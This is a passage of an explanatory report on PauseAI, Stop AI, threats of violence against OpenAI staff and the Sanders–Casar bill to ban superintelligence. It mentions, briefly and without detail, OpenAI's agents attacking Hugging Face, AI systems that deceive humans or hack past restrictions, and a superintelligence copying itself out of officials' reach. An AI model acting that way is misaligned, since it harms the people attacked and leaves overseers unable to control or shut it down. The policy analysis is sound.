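Amodei announced one delay that did not depend on competitors. Anthropic put off pre-training its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter had asked every company to pause for six months, about four times as long. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported. Tech Trenches objected that nobody could verify the pre-training delay because nobody outside the company had seen the original training date.

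Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supported much of the legislation Amodei proposed. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the safety standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". He also thought the company was racing towards superintelligence and encouraging others to follow.

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. PauseAI could not accept any superintelligence, however limited, until its two conditions were met, and Stop AI would never accept one.

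## Threats of violence and how the two groups answered them

PauseAI and Stop AI both forbid violence, and neither has called for it. But San Francisco police have twice dealt with an alleged threat to kill people at OpenAI by a man with some connection to the groups. The first case, in November 2025, involved Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI. The man in the second case had posted on PauseAI's public chat server and Stop AI's forum before he allegedly attacked Sam Altman's home in April 2026.

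### Kirchner's expulsion and the lockdown at OpenAI

On Sunday 16 November 2025, Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting after disagreeing with the others about the message for a demonstration, according to Matthew Hall, Stop AI's new leader, and Wynd Kaufmyn. Hall said that Kirchner confronted him that evening, demanded access to the group's money and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Kaufmyn did not see this, but she went to the hospital with Hall, where staff examined him for a concussion.

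Kirchner apologised the next day. He also told Hall that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me", according to Hall's account in Morgan. Members called the police about him that Monday, but nothing came of it. On Friday 21 November, after Kirchner missed a court hearing over the OpenAI blockade, members went to his home in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty. He had left his laptop and phone but taken his bicycle. The group then contacted the police again and warned security staff at the big AI companies.

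WIRED reported that OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside that day, and to remove their badges and avoid clothes with the company's logo when they left. A member of the company's security team wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity".

The accounts of what Kirchner had threatened differ:

- **Stop AI** said in a public statement that he had assaulted a member and renounced nonviolence, and that the member feared he might get a weapon to use against AI companies' employees. It also said it was "unaware of any specific threat".
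- **OpenAI's** message to staff said he had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees".
- **Callers to the police** said he had threatened to buy high-powered weapons and kill people at OpenAI, according to a report in The Atlantic that Futurism summarised.

Other Stop AI activists reportedly made some of those calls, which is hard to reconcile with the group's statement that it knew of no specific threat. Transformer wrote that Kirchner assaulted the member for stopping him from buying weapons, but Stop AI said only that the member had refused him access to funds. The group also said it did not think he had a weapon or any means of getting one.

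Stop AI expelled Kirchner and disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms". It ended its statement by telling him that the members cared about him and that, as far as they knew, he hadn't "yet crossed a line you can't come back from". The last words were "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found that ending very inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people had reason to fear an attack, and argued that Kirchner could never work on AI issues again.

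In December the police were still searching for him and warned that he could be armed and dangerous, according to a San Francisco Standard report that Techdirt cited. He was still missing when Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026. At the press conference that morning, she asked him on the livestream to get in touch so that they could all "go forward in unity and fight this together", Gazetteer SF reported.

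PauseAI US condemned the alleged threat and said that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded". In the same statement it acknowledged the joint protest with Kirchner in February 2024, and said it had mostly organised the event itself under its own rules. Stop AI did not exist yet, so the protest does not contradict the denial.

The two groups have since appeared at the same event, the Stop The AI Race march in March 2026. Goldman reported that members of Stop AI joined the march, and Holly Elmore gave a speech there, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. A passer-by could easily have taken the two groups for allies, although joining a third group's march does not mean they were working together.

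### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. Nobody was hurt at either place, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

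Federal prosecutors allege that he struck the building's glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026), he was carrying kerosene, incendiary devices and a document titled "Your Last Warning". In it he allegedly admitted trying to kill Altman, called for killing other AI chief executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. He also wrote about "our impending extinction".

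San Francisco's district attorney charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). He pleaded not guilty in May. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, said he had publicly supported peaceful ways of dealing with the danger of AI and had acted because of a mental health crisis, not a wish to do harm, according to AP's *Hombre acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI*. In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

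The federal announcement mentions neither PauseAI nor Stop AI. Some online commentators called him a "PauseAI activist", which the group denied. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) gives the group's account of the connection. He had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but moderators thought one was ambiguous and warned him. He never held a role in the group or came to its events. In a December 2025 message, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

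PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group usually does after a ban, but stopped because investigators might need them.

Moreno-Gama also joined Stop AI's public forum some months before the attack. Stop AI says he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

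These details come from the two groups, which had an interest in distancing themselves from him, but their accounts fit the prosecutors' version, in which he travelled from Texas and acted alone. The evidence shows that he read and wrote in the groups' public spaces, but not that anyone in either group encouraged him.

### What the groups' rules allow

PauseAI's code of conduct prohibits violence and requires members to obey the law. The group counts damage to property as violence and does not let volunteers trespass, barricade gates or chain themselves to doors. PauseAI US makes volunteers sign an agreement to be nonviolent and law-abiding. It also checks the signs at its protests and rejects any that could suggest violence, such as a picture of blood. One person is assigned to make sure nobody blocks the sidewalk.

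Stop AI's website says "non-violent resistance is the only answer", and its leaders say they are committed to nonviolence in both actions and statements. The group does not promise to obey the law, because openly breaking it is central to its strategy. At its vigil outside San Francisco City Hall in late 2025, a speaker prayed for the lives of people who work at AI companies and called those lives sacred.

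PauseAI's rule is easier to apply than Stop AI's because a volunteer can usually find out whether an action is legal. Stop AI's members have to decide for themselves where obstruction ends and violence begins. Padlocking an empty office is clearly peaceful, but blocking a door with people inside could trap them in a fire, and cutting a data centre's power could endanger people indirectly.

PauseAI does, however, accept that governments might in extreme cases need military intervention to enforce a pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in TIME in 2023, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. This is consistent with PauseAI's rules, because governments would use force under an agreement, and most people accept that police may do things that private citizens may not. But critics can reasonably point out that PauseAI thinks the danger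 is serious enough to justify killing in some circumstances.

### Whether extinction claims invite violence

Transformer describes how the attack might have looked to a radicalised young man who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone. To him, burning down a chief executive's house could seem the lesser evil, like diverting a runaway trolley towards one person to save many others.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic of both groups, made this case to Goldman. She said Elmore was "raising the stakes about doom", though she did not accuse her of advocating violence. She thought talk of an apocalypse could radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody told them to hurt anyone. Her example was a 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds a sign saying that humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI. Transformer reported that the film's interviewer, John Sherman, later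 lost a job at the Center for AI Safety after it came out that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk.

Supporters of Stop AI have made the same accusation against other people. Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism who appeared on the group's first podcast, warned in 2025 that people worried about AGI might start talking about targeted killings, and mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing. Stop AI later had to warn the police about one of its own founders, whom Torres denounced.

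To get from extinction to violence, a person needs more than the belief that AI is deadly. The whole argument would be:

1. If nobody stops the AI companies, they will kill everyone.
2. Peaceful methods will not stop them in time.
3. Violence would.
4. It is right to harm a few people in order to save everyone.

PauseAI and Stop AI both teach something like the first claim, and both reject the third. Their objection is strong, because killing a chief executive would not destroy his company's models or stop his rivals, and a government would be more likely to respond by protecting the companies than by regulating them. Elmore was flying to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when Altman's home was attacked, and she had to answer questions about the suspect when she landed.

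The calculation that makes violence look justified could equally show that it isn't. With about 8 billion people alive, an act that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. If the act instead discredited the people asking for a treaty and raised the chance by one point, it would cause 80 million deaths on average. An attacker cannot know which would happen, and has good reason to suspect that the act would raise the risk.

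Whether frightening claims are true doesn't depend on whether they sometimes push people to violence, as Weiss-Blatt says they do. A scientist who expected an epidemic would still have to warn people, knowing that someone might panic. She would also have to avoid exaggerating, and Stop AI did exaggerate when it put the chance of extinction above 99%. After Kirchner disappeared, Remmelt Ellen, who had defended that figure, asked people to stop saying that AGI may kill everyone by 2027.

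Other researchers doubt that extinction claims are the main cause. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He pointed to the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery. In *Beyond Misuse*, a counterterrorism journal article, Veilleux-Lepage (2026) argues that AI is changing the conditions that have historically led to political violence, including jobs, trust in institutions and daily relationships. If so, some people will be angry enough to attack AI companies without ever having thought about superintelligence.

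PauseAI and Stop AI also claim to make violence less likely. PauseAI wrote that the alternative to organised, peaceful movements is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI said its work gave people "something other than violence to do". That may be true of many members, but the two known cases are discouraging. Kirchner had spent more than a year organising peaceful protests, and Moreno-Gama had been in PauseAI's server for two years. Nobody can tell how often the groups talk people out of violence, because successes would not appear in the news.

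Moderators also face a difficult choice when someone asks about violence. Banning him cuts him off from people who might have talked him out of it, but letting the conversation continue may allow the forum to be used to plan an attack. Stop AI's answer to Moreno-Gama kept discussion of violence off its forum, but he left and nobody there knew what he did next.

### Permanence, certainty and tactics

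Nothing in either case suggests that Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban was the problem. Moreno-Gama spent far longer in the server of PauseAI, which wants a temporary pause, and he allegedly wrote about extinction, not about how long a ban should last. Kirchner did want a permanent ban, but so do Hall and Kaufmyn, who called the police. A person who expects a catastrophe next year has the same reason to panic whether he wants AI stopped for ten years or forever. If anything, violence makes less sense as a way to get a permanent ban, because nobody could keep up the violence forever.

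The certainty of the belief probably matters more, mainly through its effect on people. The 80 million lives in the example above are the same whether extinction starts out 10% or 99% likely, but someone who is sure it will happen may stop sleeping, or give up the job and friends that would otherwise steady him. Kirchner's friends said he was constantly afraid that AI would kill his sister. But plenty of people share his belief and have never threatened anyone, and in both cases people close to the man also described a mental health crisis. A frightening belief can give someone in a crisis a target even if it didn't cause the crisis.

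The belief that time is short seems the most dangerous part. Hall said Kirchner was exasperated by the movement's slow progress. Stop AI claimed in 2024 that AGI might arrive that year and that a few people could stop it with blockades. A member who believed this could conclude, when the blockades failed, that only violence was left. PauseAI's supporters may be less exposed to this danger because the group expects to spend years winning over voters and politicians, though it too tells people to act as if the deadline could be close.

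Civil disobedience did not lead Kaufmyn or Guido Reichstadter to violence, and Moreno-Gama allegedly turned to violence without ever joining a blockade. But Stop AI's argument for breaking the law sets no limit on which crimes it could justify. Part of Kaufmyn's necessity defence was that her blockade was less dangerous than human extinction. Almost any crime is less dangerous than extinction, so that reasoning alone would excuse acts far worse than a blockade. Stop AI rules out such acts through a separate commitment to nonviolence, which members must keep even when they think it isn't working. PauseAI forbids all illegal acts, so its volunteers don't have to decide which crimes an emergency would excuse.

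Stop AI has tried to strengthen that commitment since Kirchner left. Members of Extinction Rebellion have been mentoring the group, and Kaufmyn told Morgan that Stop AI was working on its internal culture. Under Hall, it has also moved away from banners that read "AI Will Kill Us All". That change had begun before the assault, and Hall thought it had made Kirchner feel betrayed and scared. A gentler message may keep frightened newcomers from despair, but it could also convince members already certain of extinction that the group no longer takes the danger seriously.

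## The Sanders–Casar bill: a permanent ban and a temporary pause in one law

On 23 September 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. PauseAI and Stop AI disagree mainly about whether a halt should ever end. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI below that level.

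Sanders had announced the bill on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Casar were responding to the summer's incidents, especially the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), also cited the companies' own promises. Meta and OpenAI had said in 2025 that they would stop developing systems they could not operate safely, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. These were promises to stop until safeguards were ready, so they support the bill's pause better than its permanent ban.

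### How the sponsors define superintelligence

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their short summary from early September, defined it as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, defined it as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

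The early wording would have permanently banned AGI too, as Stop AI wants, and might have covered a product already on sale. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as AGI. Under the later wording, OpenAI could argue that the ban doesn't cover a model that matches people but doesn't exceed them.

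The later wording still leaves unclear which humans AI should be compared with. A model might beat the average adult at most written tasks but lose to the best specialist at nearly all of them. The bill's ban could therefore cover AI that falls well short of far exceeding every human.

Both versions also cover an AI that could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government, however it compares with people in other ways. A British bill uses only this criterion. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on both countries' bills. ControlAI, the lobbying organisation, drafted the British one, and Alex Sobel MP introduced it in September. It defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or disable human authorities (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On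 AI Regulation?*, 2026).

Under that definition, an AI could be smarter than everyone in Britain and still be legal if officials could reliably overrule it. PauseAI might accept such a system, but Stop AI would not, because it wants human thought to stay ahead of AI. Sobel's proposal is a private member's bill, and few of those become law without the government's support. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti (2026), urged governments not to wait for another warning shot before acting.

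### The traits that could lead to superintelligence

The American bill also prohibits systems that fall short of superintelligence but have dangerous abilities. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading of the bill's text in a libertarian magazine, explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

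Changing "match or exceed" to "exceeds" removed systems that only match people from the definition of superintelligence. The change made less difference than it seems to, because the research trait would cover nearly any AGI.

Reason argues that the research trait would also outlaw the leading companies' current models. The sponsors wrote that today's AI "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research.

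Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* is more reassuring, and says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both articles could be right, since an older or weaker chatbot may have none of the traits. Much would depend on how officials interpreted the traits. Almost any chatbot can bluff in a card game, and few would remain legal if that counted as deceiving humans. The ban on possession could also apply to people who keep a copy of a capable open model at home, and Stop AI's plan to destroy existing models has the same problem.

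The sponsors seem to regard these traits as more fixable than superintelligence. Their new department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", so a company might be able to keep a model after training the ability out of it. Casar has also proposed a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement. In the podcast interview that Reason cites, he said he wanted to stop companies from pursuing it unchecked "until we have better control on the situation". This is a vague condition for lifting the restriction, but it means Casar was asking for a pause on the process most likely to produce superintelligence.

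### The pause and the department that would end it

The pause would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. PauseAI proposes the same compute limit, and it is the first of Stop AI's two caps. A company could keep training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 unless the model turned out to have one of the prohibited traits.

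The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would submit their plans to the department before developing an advanced model and get its approval before releasing it. A board of AI experts would advise the department.

This condition is much easier to meet than PauseAI's. Officials would have to write rules, but nobody would have to show that a powerful AI was safe before the pause ended. The rules might require strong evidence of safety, in which case the halt would continue for any company that couldn't supply it, or they might require very little. Governments can create departments quickly when they want to. Congress established the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 and it opened the following January, although it consisted mostly of existing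 agencies.

The length of the pause would therefore depend heavily on the president, who would choose the department's head. A president who wanted faster progress could appoint someone to write loose rules within months. One who neglected the department would leave it without rules, and the pause would continue until a court or Congress intervened. PauseAI would give approval power to an international agency, so no single government could end the pause this way.

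### Penalties and destruction

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The government could also seize the intellectual property and other assets involved.

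Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In criminal law, a reckless person knows there is a serious risk of causing the prohibited result and goes ahead anyway. Suppose a company trained a model with 9×10^24 FLOP, just under the limit, and the model turned out to be able to automate AI research. Its managers would not have intended this, but a prosecutor could argue that they knew it might happen, because developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do. This would make training any very capable model legally risky. The sponsors could reply that if the law covered only intentional violations, it would excuse every company that said it hadn't expected the result.

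The department could disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, and it would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Stop AI would go further and have governments destroy every model as capable as GPT-4. But the department might try to destroy a system too late, since an AI that could overthrow a government might already have copied itself to computers that officials couldn't reach. If the bill prevented a catastrophe, it would probably do so by stopping companies from building systems that automate research or resist being shut down.

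### What "permanent" means in a statute

The bill's ban is permanent in the sense that it has no expiry date and the new department could not lift it. Congress could still repeal it, like any other law. As Landes points out, that would take a new act of Congress, whereas the pause would end without one.

If the bill became law and Congress never returned to the subject, superintelligence would still be illegal in 50 years. Anyone who wanted to build it would need a repeal, which would have to pass the House, usually win 60 of the 100 senators, and be signed by the president. A company would find that much harder than persuading one department that its newest safety method worked.

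However, Congress could repeal the ban without any evidence that superintelligence was safe. It could do so because it feared falling behind China, or because voters had lost interest. A permanent ban might therefore end sooner than a pause with a strict condition for lifting it, especially if the pause was part of a treaty that other countries were also enforcing.

The United States has lifted open-ended restrictions before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear reactors under a government monopoly with no end date, but Congress let private companies build them under licence eight years later. Prohibition lasted less than 14 years even though it was in the Constitution, which is far harder to change than a statute.

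Supporters of PauseAI have a reason to accept the permanent ban, since Congress could lift it if someone solved the control problem. They might still prefer a stated condition for lifting it, so that researchers would know what they had to show. Supporters of Stop AI have more reason to worry that the ban might not last. It would have no planned end, but a later majority could repeal it for reasons unrelated to safety.

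Some people who endorsed the bill also seem to care more about stopping now than about stopping forever. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reported that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could go either "extremely right or extremely wrong", while Stop AI would not agree that it could go right.

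### Two bans with a way back

Sanders' earlier bill for a moratorium on new data centres, *AI Data Center Moratorium*, quotes the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that would be lifted only after scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and there was "strong public buy-in". Sanders and Casar's new bill keeps the prohibition but drops both conditions.

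Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is also a ban with conditions. The table compares the three.

| | What it would halt | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanders–Casar: ban** | Superintelligence | Repeal by Congress; the bill sets no condition |
| **Sanders–Casar: pause** | Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | A working federal department with safety rules and a review process |
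| **October 2025 statement** | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| **Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues** | Advances in dangerous AI capabilities, to prevent premature superintelligence | AI development can proceed without the risks of extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse |

The statement would make public support a separate requirement, so superintelligence could remain illegal even after scientists agreed it was safe. This could satisfy some members of Stop AI who fear that AGI would take the meaning out of people's work. They could keep the ban without proving that control is impossible if they persuaded enough people to oppose superintelligence, though they would lose it if the public changed its mind.

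Scher and colleagues also require more than a solution to the control problem before their halt could end. An AI that reliably obeyed its owners could still start a war or help a terrorist, and the halt would continue while those risks remained. Read literally, the condition "without these risks" might never be met, because few powerful technologies carry no risk of misuse. Governments would have to decide how much risk to accept, as they would with PauseAI's demand for safety.

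### The objections about China and lost benefits

President Trump opposes restrictions of this kind. The day before the sponsors introduced the bill, he told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also said that whoever won superintelligence would win, and that America was well ahead of China. He had ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, which would make it confusing to enforce a law that banned one and allowed the other.

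Trump's argument depends on people being able to control a superintelligence. If they could, letting China build one first could be a disaster for the United States. The bill's sponsors doubt that people could control it, and if nobody could, the country that built it first would not have won anything. Someone who shares the sponsors' doubts might still object that a domestic pause would let a less careful country continue. This is a serious problem if Scher and colleagues are right that a Chinese company could catch up in about six months.

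Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies set limits according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". He had also complained that AI was less regulated than a food truck. Those are good arguments for regulating American companies, but they do not answer the objection about China, because a superintelligence built there, unlike a food truck, could harm people everywhere.

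Sanders's answer is to seek an agreement with China, as Ronald Reagan did with Mikhail Gorbachev over nuclear weapons. The bill would make this official American policy and have the new department work with the State Department to pursue agreements. It would also use export controls to keep other countries from building superintelligence. But the bill could not bind China, and the American pause would begin with or without a treaty.

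The comparison with Reagan helps Sanders only partly. In 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other, which shows that rivals can agree to give up powerful weapons. But Reagan had deployed new American missiles in Europe before he signed it, and his admirers credit that pressure for the deal. An opponent of the bill could argue that America should keep its lead in AI for the same reason. The treaty was meant to last indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

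On lost benefits, Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. This is a strong reply for specialised tools, since a developer could use 3,000 times as much compute as AlphaFold 2 took and stay under the bill's limit. It is weaker for someone who thinks that only a superintelligence could cure ageing or every cancer, because the bill would rule out those cures for as long as the ban lasted.

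Even some campaigners against superintelligence found the bill too strong. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, OpenAI has suggested gradually raising the limits on AI's intelligence as safety techniques improve. PauseAI could use a similar process after its pause, but it would want proof of safety first.

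### Where the bill stands

The bill's Senate version, S. 5493, and House version, H.R. 10538, went to committee, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In a December speech, Sanders called AI a national emergency and said he would revive the legislation in the new Congress.

His chances there are better because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. The sponsors had wanted the party to make the bill a top priority if that happened. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, has since called for a pause on advanced AI, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence. But Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans.

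Casar thinks his narrower bill might attract some of them. Sanders also has allies on the right, and in September he attended a conference on AI alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. A narrow law against recursive self-improvement would still remove one of the most likely routes to superintelligence, though it would not settle whether a ban should be permanent.

The "Freeze AI Now" rallies and walkouts on 20 October took place while the bill was in committee. The slogan would suit either group, since a freeze can be temporary or permanent.

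### What the polls measure

Public opinion matters to all of these plans, and the October 2025 statement makes it part of the condition for lifting its proposed prohibition. But polls on AI rarely distinguish people who never want superintelligence from people who would accept it once it was shown to be safe.

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside its statement. Of those polled, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% figure combines support for PauseAI's position with support for Stop AI's, so it is good evidence that people want some kind of halt, but it does not measure how long they want it to last.

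YouGov asked about the two ideas more separately in a British poll of 2,344 adults, carried out for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025. In that poll, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them, and 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% must have said yes to both. Someone might reasonably want proof of safety for ordinary AI and a ban on anything smarter than people, which is close to what Sanders and Casar propose. But the question about outlawing development did not cover whether the law should ever change.

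The polls Stop AI cites have the same weakness, since people who want regulators to prevent superintelligence now might want them to reconsider in ten years.

Other evidence of a backlash against AI is about different problems. In a 2026 poll by the Associated Press, the research centre NORC and the University of Chicago, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Landes reports that about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures restricting data centres passed in the November elections. The campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Someone who votes against a local data centre may not mind if a company trains the same model in another state.

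A pollster could separate the two positions by also asking, "If scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely, should the law then allow it?" A yes would be closer to PauseAI's position, and a no to Stop AI's.
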